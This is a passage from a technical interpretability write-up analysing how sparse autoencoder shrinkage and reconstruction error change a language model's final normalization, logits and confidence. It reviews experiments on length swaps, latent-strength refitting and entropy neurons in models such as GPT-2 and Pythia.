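| 2 | 1.168 | 0.993 | 1.9° |
| 5 | 1.134 | 0.964 | 3.9° |
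| 10 | 1.078 | 0.916 | 4.6° |
| 30 | 1.014 | 0.862 | 2.6° |

Near the end of the model, where later layers add little, the final normalization restores nearly all the length that the earlier part lost. An early layer is more like the bottom row, because residual vectors tend to grow through the network (exponentially, in work that Rushing and Nanda cite). Later additions then make up most of the final length, so the earlier part keeps almost the full 15% loss. The effect also varies by token. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the residual vector of a text's first token is nearly ten times as long as those of other tokens, so additions that would noticeably turn another token's vector may hardly change the direction of the first token's.

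None of this settles what happens to confidence. Suppose the model prefers one token to another by a logit gap of 2, which gives it a probability of 0.88 if these are the only two tokens. With a later addition of length 5, there are at least two possibilities:

- The earlier part and the later addition contribute 1 each. The gap becomes $0.964 + 1.134 = 2.10$, and the probability rises to 0.89.
- The earlier part contributes 3 and the later addition takes back 1. The gap becomes $2.89 - 1.13 = 1.76$, and the probability falls to 0.85.

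The second pattern is realistic. Rushing and Nanda describe MLP neurons late in the model that partly cancel the output of earlier components, which is known as erasure. Shortening the residual stream gives these neurons more influence than they had in training.

Naihin and Stambler's experiments on Qwen3-8B support the view that length has a small effect on the output through later layers. They took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts and swapped either the lengths or the directions of their residual vectors. Swapping directions changed the output 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence, and the ratio rose with depth. They attribute the rise to there being fewer layers left in which length can influence direction, which agrees with the small change in direction in the top row of the table.

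The ratios were much smaller in a harsher test that multiplied a vector's length by factors from 0.5 to 5. Giving the vector a random direction instead changed the output 2.2 times as much at layer 9 and 11.6 times as much at layer 27. Shortening a vector by 15% is far milder than halving or quintupling its length, so the swaps are probably the better guide to shrinkage.

A reconstruction can also be too long, which shifts the weights the other way. Naihin and Stambler trained a TopK-type SAE on layer 18 whose reconstructions were 9.5 times too long on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. In the example with lengths 10 and 5, increasing the 10 to 95 would cut the later layers' contributions by 88%. The 9.5 figure is hard to reconcile with the same SAE explaining 77% of variance overall, so it may not describe a typical token.

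### Shortening one layer's output

An SAE on an MLP's output, or a transcoder in place of the MLP, shortens only one term of the sum that forms the final vector. The other terms, earlier and later, keep their length, so they contribute more to the logits after normalization. Suppose the MLP's output has length 3, and the rest of the final vector is perpendicular to it and has length 10. Shortening the output to 2.55 reduces the total length from 10.44 to 10.32. The MLP's contributions to the logits then fall by 14%, and all the others rise by 1.2%.

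The rise looks negligible, but it applies to much larger numbers. Let the gap between two tokens be 10 logits, of which the MLP supplies 1. At a fixed divisor, shortening would cost 0.15 logits. Rushing and Nanda's formula, which works for gaps as well as single logits, gives

$$0.0117 \times 10 - 1.0117 \times 0.15 = -0.035.$$

More than three quarters of the loss has disappeared. If the MLP supplied only 0.5 of the 10 logits, the gap would grow.

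Rushing and Nanda observed this compensation when they removed attention heads, which shortens the heads' outputs to zero. In one late head of Pythia-160M, they examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 99% when they used its average output, and on 91% when they used its output from unrelated text. They roughly estimate that the change in the divisor makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a stable average, and they advise against treating the figure as precise.

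Shrinking a head's output shortens the residual stream much less than removing it does. Removing a last-layer head can shorten the stream by about 5%. If the head's output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, shrinking that output by 15% would shorten the stream by about 1.4%, which would increase a 10-logit gap by 0.14 logits.

In some models, the effect depends on exactly where the reconstruction is inserted. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the model family, describes an RMSNorm on the output of each sublayer as well as on its input. If a reconstruction is inserted before the output normalization, that step cancels any uniform loss of length before it reaches the residual stream. This also holds for attention-head outputs, because only a linear map separates them from the normalization. A reconstruction inserted after the normalization stays too short. Lieberum and colleagues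 trained their Gemma transcoders on inputs taken just after the MLP's input normalization. Those inputs all have length $\sqrt{D}$, so only the transcoder's output can be too short.

### Directions that the logits barely register

The divisor's role is easiest to see in the null space of the unembedding, because a vector there contributes to $S$ and to almost nothing else. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found this space with a singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix stretches them. In GPT-2 small, the matrix shrinks roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions almost to zero. They call this an effective null space because the singular values are tiny but not exactly zero.

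Split the last residual vector into a readable part $r$, which can move the logits, and a null-space part $n$. These are perpendicular by construction. Suppose an SAE keeps a fraction $\alpha_r$ of the first and $\alpha_n$ of the second. The unembedding acts only on $r$, so every logit is multiplied by

$$k = \frac{\alpha_r\,\|x\|}{\sqrt{\alpha_r^2\|r\|^2 + \alpha_n^2\|n\|^2}} = \frac{\alpha_r}{\text{norm ratio}}.$$

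The logits grow if the readable part loses a smaller share of its length than the whole vector does, and shrink if it loses a larger share. The original vector has a readable part of length 8 and a null-space part of length 6, so its total length is 10. The last column again assumes two tokens with a logit gap of 2.

| Readable part kept | Null-space part kept | New length | Logits multiplied by | Probability of the preferred token |
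|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 85% | 85% | 8.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 50% | 8.54 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| 85% | 100% | 9.07 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 85% | 50% | 7.43 | 1.14 | 0.91 |

The second and third rows have almost the same norm ratio, but only one of them changes the output. In the last row, the model is more confident than before even though the readable part has shrunk by 15%, because the null-space part has shrunk more.

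All these changes are pure confidence distortion. Multiplying the logits by 1.17 is the same as setting the temperature to 0.85, and multiplying them by 0.94 is a temperature of 1.07. If the text follows the original probabilities, the average loss rises by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(k-1)^2\,\text{Var}(z),$$

where the variance of the logits is taken over the model's own next-token distribution. In the two-token example the variance is 0.42, so the cost is 0.006 nats for $k = 1.17$ and less than 0.001 nats for $k = 0.94$. Real vocabularies can have a larger variance, but it would have to reach about 7 before a multiplier of 1.17 cost 0.1 nats.

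The example also assumes that the null space holds a large share of the vector's length. If the squared length of GPT-2 small's vector were spread evenly over all directions, a dozen of them would hold 1.6% of it, and halving the vector's component in those directions would raise the logits by only 0.6%. The effect becomes large only if the model concentrates length in the null space, as the entropy neurons appear to do.

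It isn't obvious whether an SAE would shorten the null-space part or the readable part more. Its training loss doesn't depend on the unembedding, so it penalizes error in the null space as much as equal error anywhere else. If the null-space part is nearly constant across tokens, the decoder bias can supply it without any sparsity penalty, so the readable part shrinks relative to it and confidence falls. If the null-space part instead depends on many weak latents, the sparsity penalty removes most of it and confidence rises.

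### Losing a component altogether

Missing features also change the divisor. Suppose a last-layer reconstruction is perfect except that it omits a component perpendicular to the rest, with 20% of the squared length. The remaining vector has $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.894$ of the original length, so after normalization every remaining contribution is $1/0.894 = 1.118$ times as large as it would be with the original vector.

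An SAE with $\gamma = 1$ that misses a fifth of the squared length is in this situation. At the last layer, the length lost to missing components affects the logits, but any uniform shrinkage on top of it cancels. For example, the layer-4 figures from Pythia-70m are a norm ratio of 0.86 and an implied $\gamma$ of 0.93. If a last-layer SAE had the same figures and its shrinkage were uniform, the surviving contributions would rise by a factor of $0.93/0.86 = 1.08$, and the 7% shrinkage would not affect the logits.

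Inflating the survivors doesn't have to make the model more confident, since the missing component may have supported the preferred token. With a gap of 2:

| Missing component's contribution to the gap | New gap | Probability of the preferred token |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.80 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 2.24 | 0.90 |
| 0.21 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 0.84 |

Removing a component that holds a fifth of the squared length makes the model more confident if the component supplied less than $1 - \sqrt{0.8}$, or 10.6%, of the logit gap. A temperature change can correct for a null-space change, but usually not for the loss of a readable component, because that loss affects different tokens differently.

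### Why shrinkage has no fixed effect on confidence

Shrinkage makes a model less confident if the model has no final normalization. Baroni and colleagues built such models by replacing the divisor in GPT-2's normalization with a constant and fine-tuning. In one of them, shortening the last residual vector to 85% of its length would multiply its contribution to each logit by 0.85, reducing a logit gap of 2 to 1.7 and a probability of 0.88 to 0.85. With normalization, the same shortening has no effect, and whether any remaining change raises or lowers confidence depends on which parts of the vector shrank more than others.

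The L1 penalty shrinks weak latents proportionally more than strong ones. In the earlier example, the strengths of two perpendicular latents fell from 5 and 0.6 to 4.5 and 0.1. With a last-layer SAE, the final normalization leaves the strong latent contributing 1.007 times as much as it did originally, and the weak one 0.19 times as much. The effect on confidence depends on whether the weak latent originally widened or narrowed the gap. If the strong latent added 3 to the gap and the weak one subtracted 1, the gap grows from 2 to 2.83 and the probability rises to 0.94. If each added 1, the gap falls from 2 to 1.19 and the probability to 0.77.

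Both arrangements probably occur. Tanyel and Ayvaz found strong opposition between parts of the last residual vector in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using pairs of movie reviews with opposite sentiments. Copying the whole vector from one review to the other moved the log odds of the answer by the expected amount. Copying only one learned direction moved them three times as far. To a first approximation, the remaining directions must have moved the log odds the opposite way by twice the expected amount. Training had searched for a direction with a large effect, so the result shows that opposing parts exist but not that an SAE would tend to drop one side.

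The algebra gives no reason to expect an L1 SAE to raise or lower confidence on average over many tokens, but it might do so in practice. For example, if weak latents mostly represent alternatives to the top token, the SAE would tend to raise confidence. Whether they do is an empirical question.

### Where the algebra is only approximate

Real components are rarely perpendicular to the rest of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head's output often points partly along the rest of the stream because several components support the same prediction, and that this is why removing the head shortens the stream. Alignment makes the divisor fall further, but it also makes the lost length less harmful. Suppose the MLP output of length 3 pointed exactly along the rest of the stream, which has length 10. Shortening the output to 2.55 would reduce the total from 13 to 12.55 without changing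 its direction, so the logits would stay the same. If the output pointed the opposite way, shortening it would lengthen the total from 7 to 7.45, again with no effect on the logits. For small errors, only the part perpendicular to the total vector affects the logits.

The calculations for a splice before the last layer also hold the later layers' outputs fixed. If the stream is shortened uniformly, this assumption is exact for the next sublayer but not for the ones after it, whose inputs combine the stream and the earlier sublayers' outputs in different proportions. After an uneven change, even the next sublayer gets a different input. Rushing and Nanda found that later layers often compensate when a head is removed. When they replaced the output of one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final MLP compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The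 compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original loss, so a constant correction to the formulas wouldn't account for it.

Soft-capping is a complication at the very end of some models. Gemma 2 passes its final logits through

$$z \leftarrow 30\tanh(z/30),$$

which keeps them between −30 and 30. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a recent small model with a different cap, $23\,\sigma((z+5)/7.5)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which confines the logits to the range from 0 to 23. Neither cap changes the ranking of the tokens, but multiplying the logits before the cap no longer amounts to a change of temperature. Raw logits of 20 and 18 leave Gemma 2's cap with a gap of 1.37. Multiplying them by 1.17 increases that gap by only 3%. For raw logits of 28 and 26, the same multiplication reduces the gap from 0.97 to 0.91, so the model becomes less certain between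 those two tokens although both of their raw logits have grown.

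## Experiments that change only the length or only the latent strengths

According to the algebra, shortening the whole residual stream by one factor should hardly change a model's output, while shrinking some latents more than others could change it a lot. Experiments can test these effects separately, either by changing a vector's length while keeping its direction, or by refitting the strengths of an SAE's active latents while keeping the same latents active.

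### Swapping lengths on GPT-2 small

In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee, posting as wesg, ran the simplest test of length. Gurnee used public L1-trained SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 latents, and inserted them one layer at a time while the model processed 2 million tokens (16,000 sequences of 128). Gurnee tested the usual reconstruction and two hybrids, the original vector scaled down to the reconstruction's length and the reconstruction scaled up to the original's length.

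| Vector put into the model | Direction | Length | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, shortened | Original | Reconstruction | Almost zero |
| Reconstruction | Reconstruction | Reconstruction | High |
| Reconstruction, stretched | Reconstruction | Original | Slightly higher |

The loss of length did almost no harm by itself, and restoring it didn't help, so nearly all the damage came from the error in the reconstruction's direction. This fits the algebra, in which a uniform 15% shortening turns the final vector by at most a few degrees.

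It may seem odd that stretching made things worse. Gurnee points out that the stretched vector is further from the original, and a short calculation shows when this happens. Let the original have length 1, and let the reconstruction have length $r$ and cosine similarity $c$ with the original. The squared error is $1 + r^2 - 2rc$ before stretching and $2 - 2c$ after. For $r$ below 1, stretching increases the error whenever

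$$r > 2c - 1.$$

If a reconstruction has cosine similarity $c = 0.92$ with the original activation and $r = 0.86$ times its norm, rescaling it to the original norm raises the relative squared error from 0.157 to 0.160. A reconstruction that points slightly the wrong way has the lowest squared error when it is somewhat shorter than the original, because stretching it also enlarges the part of it that is wrong.

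Gurnee repeated the test on SAEs for GPT-2 small's attention heads and found that the change in length explained a larger share of the damage, though the share depended on the layer. This difference also follows from the algebra, because shortening one sublayer's output changes its weight relative to the rest of the residual stream. The near-zero result therefore applies to SAEs on the full residual stream, and would need testing on transcoders and MLP SAEs before being extended to them.

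### The dispute over random errors

The word "pathological" in the title of Gurnee's post refers to a different comparison. For each token, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstruction's KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times the random vector's, depending on the layer, and its loss increase was two to four times as large. For the attention SAEs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

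The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the excess didn't come from a few tokens with very high KL. It didn't come from errors accumulating over many tokens either, because when Gurnee spliced at a single token, the reconstruction's KL at that token was still more than twice the random vector's. The excess varied a lot, though. In a single-token experiment that compared each reconstruction with 500 random vectors, many reconstructions did about as well as a typical random vector and many did far worse.

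At first this looked like evidence that SAEs make errors in especially harmful directions. Gurnee also suggested that random vectors are an unfairly mild comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and the model mostly ignores 500 of them. A random error has half its squared length in the ignored dimensions, while an SAE's error probably lies mainly in the others. If KL grows with the square of the error, the random error then raises KL about half as much as an error of the same size that lies entirely in the dimensions the model uses. By the same reasoning, ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require the model to ignore 55% to 78% of its dimensions.

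Seven months later, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the comparison with errors that look more like real activations. One baseline moves the original vector along the difference between two other real activations, and another moves it along the difference between two random vectors drawn with the same covariance as real activations. Earlier work had moved each vector towards another activation, which subtracts part of the original vector and adds something new. Lee and Heimersheim avoided this subtraction because they showed that it alone makes the perturbation more damaging.

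Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result for fully random errors. With either new baseline, however, the KL was generally close to that of the SAE reconstruction, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, say the effect disappears. This slightly overstates the result, since Lee and Heimersheim still found considerable differences between layers, but most of the excess seems to have come from the choice of baseline.

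This dispute doesn't affect the result about length, because that experiment compares the original vector with a shorter copy of itself and uses no random baseline.

### What equal scaling leaves open

Gurnee's swaps multiply every part of a vector by the same factor. Uneven shrinkage changes the reconstruction's direction, so Gurnee's table includes its effect in the damage from direction. The swaps rule out large damage from the missing length, but shrinkage could still cause some of the directional damage.

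These experiments also provide little evidence about confidence, because Gurnee reported KL and loss but not entropy. This hardly matters for the shortened originals. If the logits have a variance of 2, multiplying them all by 1.03 gives a KL of only about 0.001 nats, which would be negligible next to the damage from an SAE. A small change in confidence could therefore have gone unnoticed, but its effect on the loss would have been just as small. The missing entropy matters more for the reconstructions themselves, because their high KL could come from a wrong temperature, a wrong ranking of tokens, or both.

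All of Gurnee's results come from GPT-2 small, and Gurnee warned that other models might behave differently. Engels and colleagues offer a partial check on newer models with their study of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Lieberum and colleagues trained without an L1 penalty but whose reconstructions are still about 10% too short. A linear map from the original activation could predict much of these SAEs' errors, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the map had simply learned to undo shrinkage. If it had, the predicted error would point along the original vector, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was around 0.5.

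That value is close to what missing features alone would produce. An unbiased SAE whose reconstructions are 10% too short misses 19% of the squared length, and its error has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.19} = 0.44$ with the original. If the map captures half of the error's squared length, the captured part has a similarity of $0.44/\sqrt{0.5} = 0.62$. So the measurement shows no sign of uniform shrinkage in these SAEs, even though their reconstructions are 10% too short.

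### Refitting the strengths

Testing uneven shrinkage requires scaling each latent separately. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey did this with their SAEs trained on Pythia-70m. They inserted a multiplier for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, then resumed training without the L1 penalty. In three of their six versions they froze the encoder, so each token activated the same latents as before. In the other three they also trained some or all of the encoder's parameters, and the SAEs became much less sparse.

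The measure of damage is perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy. The perplexity gap is the spliced model's perplexity minus the original model's. The figures below are averages over the six layers.

| What the fine-tuning could change | Squared error removed | Perplexity gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training continued, penalty included | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| One multiplier per latent | 6.0% | 15.6% |
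| Multipliers and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Multipliers, decoder bias and decoder directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The first row shows that extra training doesn't explain the gains. The second row is the most direct test of latent strengths, since the active latents and their directions stay the same. The last row is a less direct test because retraining turned the decoder directions by roughly 10 degrees (an average cosine similarity of 0.983 between old and new), so some of its gain may come from better features.

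The repairs also look somewhat larger in perplexity than in nats. Wright and Sharkey's average of 24.1% implies that the unmodified model had a perplexity of about 39.6, which we can use to convert their results into loss gaps. The table shows the version with the whole decoder retrained.

| Layer | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Loss gap before (nats) | Loss gap after (nats) | Share of loss gap removed |
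|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8 | 78.8 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 20% |
| 2 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 14% |
| 3 | 85.3 | 75.2 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 16% |
| 4 | 85.1 | 75.7 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 15% |
| 5 | 67.6 | 61.8 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 17% |
| 6 | 73.2 | 61.3 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 29% |

Measured in nats, the average share of the loss gap closed is about 19%. For the version with only multipliers, converting to nats lowers the share from 15.6% to roughly 12%. More than four fifths of the gap therefore remained after either repair.

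The row for layer 6 is the most informative. Layer 6 is the model's last layer, where a uniform change in length doesn't affect the output, and its reconstructions had almost the right length both before and after fine-tuning. Yet it had the largest proportional improvement of the six layers. All of that improvement must have come from changes in the reconstructions' direction, caused by changes in the balance between latents, the decoder bias or the latents' directions.

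Fine-tuning also reduced the loss gap by about twice the percentage by which it reduced the squared error. If every part of the error did damage in proportion to its squared size, removing 8.8% of the squared error would remove about 8.8% of the loss gap. The error that fine-tuning removed must therefore have been more harmful than average. The difference was larger in layer 1, where fine-tuning removed 3% of the squared error and 20% of the loss gap.

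### Why one factor for everything isn't enough

The two latents from the earlier example, with correct strengths of 5 and 0.6, show why separate multipliers succeed where a single one fails. The penalty reduces them to 4.5 and 0.1. Here are the strengths after each kind of repair, together with the angle between the repaired vector and the original:

| Repair | Strong latent | Weak latent | Angle |
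|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.1 | 5.6° |
| One factor of 1.11 for both | 5.01 | 0.11 | 5.6° |
| Factors of 1.11 and 6 | 5 | 0.6 | 0° |

The single factor halves the squared error, but at the last layer it would not change the logits. The weak latent is still almost absent, and only changing the ratio between the latents restores it.

On real activations, stretching every reconstruction by the same factor helps less, even with the squared error. In layer 4 of Pythia-70m, where the implied $\gamma$ was 0.93, the best uniform factor would remove less than 3% of the error, while retraining the decoder removed 10%. Restoring the original activation's length, as in Gurnee's test, also stretches the reconstruction more than the best uniform factor would.

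Separate multipliers still don't fully correct the latents' strengths, because a latent's strength varies from token to token and the penalty subtracts roughly the same amount each time. Suppose a latent should have a strength of 0.6 on half of its tokens and 2 on the other half. With $\lambda = 1$, the SAE returns 0.1 and 1.5. The multiplier with the smallest squared error is 1.35, which gives 0.14 and 2.03. It overshoots slightly when the latent is strong and barely helps when it is weak. Adding 0.5 whenever the latent is active would correct both. Wright and Sharkey didn't try this, so fully correcting the strengths may achieve somewhat more than their 12%.

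### Rescaling and shifting a frozen SAE

Rajamanoharan and colleagues adjusted only the latent strengths to investigate why their gated SAEs, which estimate a latent's strength separately from deciding whether it is active, lose less than ordinary L1 SAEs. One possibility was that gated SAEs simply avoid shrinkage. To check, they froze a trained L1 SAE of the same size and learned two new numbers for each latent, one to rescale its strength and one to shift it. The frozen SAE still determined which latents were active.

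The repair removed the shrinkage, but at a given L0 it improved the loss recovered only slightly, and most of the gated SAEs' advantage remained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated training also finds better encoder and decoder directions. The L1 penalty had influenced the directions throughout the original training, and correcting the strengths afterwards can't undo that influence.

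This is the closest match to the constant subtraction in the algebra, since it allows for both a multiplier and an addition. Its main weakness is that the SAEs were applied to the MLP's neurons in a one-layer transformer, GELU-1L, where damage can't build up or fade through later layers. The small share in the result is also a share of the gated SAEs' improvement, which is only part of the loss gap because gated SAEs still have a loss gap of their own. As a share of the whole gap, it is even smaller.

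### A newer repair that seems to disagree

In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) report gains that are surprisingly large compared with these results. They start from a trained SAE and replace its ReLU with a flexible curve, shared by all latents, that converts the encoder's raw output into a strength. They then fine-tune the curve, encoder and decoder together, replacing the L1 penalty with one that holds L0 at its original value. As a control, they run the same fine-tuning with the curve fixed. The results below are for layer 8 of Pythia-160m.

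| Original SAE | L0 | Original loss gap (nats) | Fine-tuned, curve fixed | Fine-tuned, curve learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 122 | 0.404 | 0.358 | 0.187 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.105 |

For the L1 SAE, the loss gap fell by more than half, and the learned curve accounts for 79% of the reduction. The designs without an L1 penalty gained little or nothing. These results may not mean that shrinkage causes around half of the loss gap, although they seem to suggest it.

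But the learned curve changes more than the latents' strengths. Yin and colleagues found that it develops a smooth jump near zero, so a latent can switch on at a substantial strength. A ReLU has no such jump, so keeping a latent silent on most tokens means subtracting from its input, which also weakens the latent whenever it is active. This probably explains why removing the L1 penalty achieved so little while the ReLU remained. With the learned curve, the encoder could become more selective without weakening the latents it selected. The share of latents that ever fired also rose from 76.2% to 99.9%, so the repaired SAE was using features that were idle in the old one. The reduction of more than half therefore combines corrected strengths, a better choice of latents and new features.

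Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the public GPT-2 small SAEs from the set Gurnee used. At layer 6 the loss gap fell from 0.142 to 0.101 nats, or 29%, although the squared error fell by only 3%. They didn't run the fixed-curve control on this SAE, so it's unknown how much of the improvement came from the curve. But Gurnee's length correction had slightly increased the damage on the same set of SAEs, so the fine-tuning repaired something other than length.

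### An error that several repairs can reach

In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) also found that a small correction removed a lot of loss. For the last 25 million training tokens, Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs to minimise both the squared error and the KL divergence from the original model's output, weighted equally. This cut the loss gap by 20% to 50% in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

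Karvonen compared this with other repairs. One left the SAE unchanged and trained low-rank adapters, small additions to the language model's weights. Another inserted a small linear map or MLP after the SAE's encoder. The inserted modules gave around 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning, but adding them to an already fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further benefit. Even a rank-2 adapter on the SAE itself, which can change a weight matrix along only two directions, gave more than half of the benefit. Karvonen takes this to mean that SAEs trained on squared error share a common error that is easy to correct.

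Shrinkage alone probably doesn't explain that common error, because TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on strengths, also improved considerably. It could be a confidence error, since changing the temperature is a simple correction that might need only a few directions in the residual stream. But training on KL rewards any change that brings the output closer to the original, including a better ranking of tokens, and Karvonen's loss figures don't separate better ranking from corrected confidence. Distinguishing them would require fitting a temperature.

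### Restoring one dominant direction

Delisle and Tan tested a correction along a single direction. In the middle layers of many models, a few tokens have enormous activations, so most of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan removed this component from the activations, trained a TopK SAE on the remainder, and added the exact component back to each reconstruction before splicing. They call this a bypass. The SAEs had 64 active latents per token, and the text came from Wikipedia.

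In the table, "other error" is the squared error outside the dominant direction.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Loss gap, standard SAE (nats) | Loss gap with bypass (nats) | Reduction in loss gap | Reduction in other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
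| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The bypass had hardly any length to restore, because the standard SAEs already reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly. Errors along it made up less than 0.3% of their total squared error. The result is therefore weaker evidence that length matters than it first appears, even though this direction supplies most of the length of the largest vectors.

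The benefit seems to come from the latents that the bypass frees. On tokens with very large activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions that partly overlap with the dominant one, which left almost none for the rest of the vector. With the bypass, the squared error outside the dominant direction on these tokens fell by 57% in GPT-2, 62% in Pythia-1.4B and 88% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

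The bypass also has a small built-in advantage, because it uses the dominant component in addition to 64 latents. Delisle and Tan checked this by cutting the SAE to 63 latents. The reduction in other error was then 68% to 80% of its original size in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

In seven of the nine models, the loss gap fell by a larger percentage than the squared error outside the dominant direction. One plausible reason is that tokens with very large activations are often attention sinks. Many later tokens attend to them, so an error in one of their vectors can affect predictions throughout the text. These tokens made up 1.4% of the total in GPT-2, so their errors have little weight in an average over all tokens.

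The bypass SAEs learned new dictionaries, so this experiment changes features as well as strengths. The loss gaps also come from a single training run per model. The 0.6% reduction for Pythia-70M could easily be noise, though Qwen's 43.8% is probably too large to be noise.

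## Ablation experiments on the directions that set confidence

Some neurons in the last layer of a language model do little except lengthen the residual vector. The final normalization divides by this greater length, which shrinks every logit and makes the model less confident. Researchers found this by ablation. They replaced a neuron's activation, or the component along a direction, with a constant, usually its average, and measured how the output changed. An SAE that weakened or lost the same directions could change the model's confidence even if it preserved the information that favors one token over another.

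### Neurons with long outputs and little effect on the logits

Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output vector $w_i$ and an activation $n_i$ that varies from token to token, and it adds $n_i w_i$ to the residual stream. In GPT-2's last layer, a few neurons have unusually long output vectors that barely move the logits. This is odd because training usually penalizes large weights (weight decay), and this penalty should shrink a long vector that serves no purpose. Wes Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons after finding that raising their activations changed the output entropy more than raising other neurons' activations did.

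Stolfo and colleagues worked out the mechanism. They first looked for long output vectors with a low value of

$$\text{LogitVar}(w_i) = \text{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w_i}{\|u_t\|\,\|w_i\|}\right),$$

which is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the cosine similarity between the neuron's output vector and each token's row $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix. They used the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In GPT-2 small, the six neurons they selected write almost entirely into the unembedding null space.

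The size of this null space seems to depend on how the model was trained. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, a training method that randomly zeroes entries of the residual stream. The unembedding matrix of the version trained with dropout responded much more weakly along its ten or so weakest directions. Entropy neurons may therefore be more common in models trained with dropout, but the comparison covers only one small model and did not examine the neurons themselves.

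### Freezing the divisor

If an entropy neuron works through length, ablating it should matter much less when the normalization's divisor can't respond. Let $x$ be the last residual vector and $\bar n_i$ the neuron's average activation. Mean ablation gives

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_i.$$

Write $\mathcal{L}(v, S)$ for the loss on the next token when the model divides the vector $v$ by $S$ before the unembedding, and $S(v)$ for the divisor that $v$ would normally get. Leaving out LayerNorm's mean subtraction and offset, the total effect and the direct effect are

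$$\text{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(x, S(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i}, S(x^{-i}))\big|,$$

$$\text{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(x, S(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i}, S(x))\big|.$$

The total effect (TE) and the direct effect (DE) differ only in the last divisor, which stays at its original value for the direct effect. The fraction $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$ estimates how much of the neuron's effect passes through the divisor. A neuron that wrote only into an exact null space would have a direct effect of zero and a fraction of 1.

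Both formulas average absolute changes in loss, so the total effect can't be read as a loss gap. A neuron that lowers the loss on half the tokens and raises it equally on the rest has a large total effect, even though removing it wouldn't change the average loss.

Stolfo and colleagues used 25,600 tokens of web text to measure the total and direct effects in GPT-2 small. The two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons from the last layer. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

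GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B also have last-layer neurons that write mostly into the null space, but the mechanism varies in strength. About 80% of these neurons' effect passes through the divisor in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, compared with 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Results from GPT-2 therefore probably overstate how cleanly these neurons separate confidence from ranking in the Pythia and Gemma models, which much SAE research uses.

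### One neuron on repeated text

The strongest example in GPT-2 small is neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average and compared losses token by token. Without the cap, the loss was slightly higher where the model was right but rose much less where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's high activation limited the loss.

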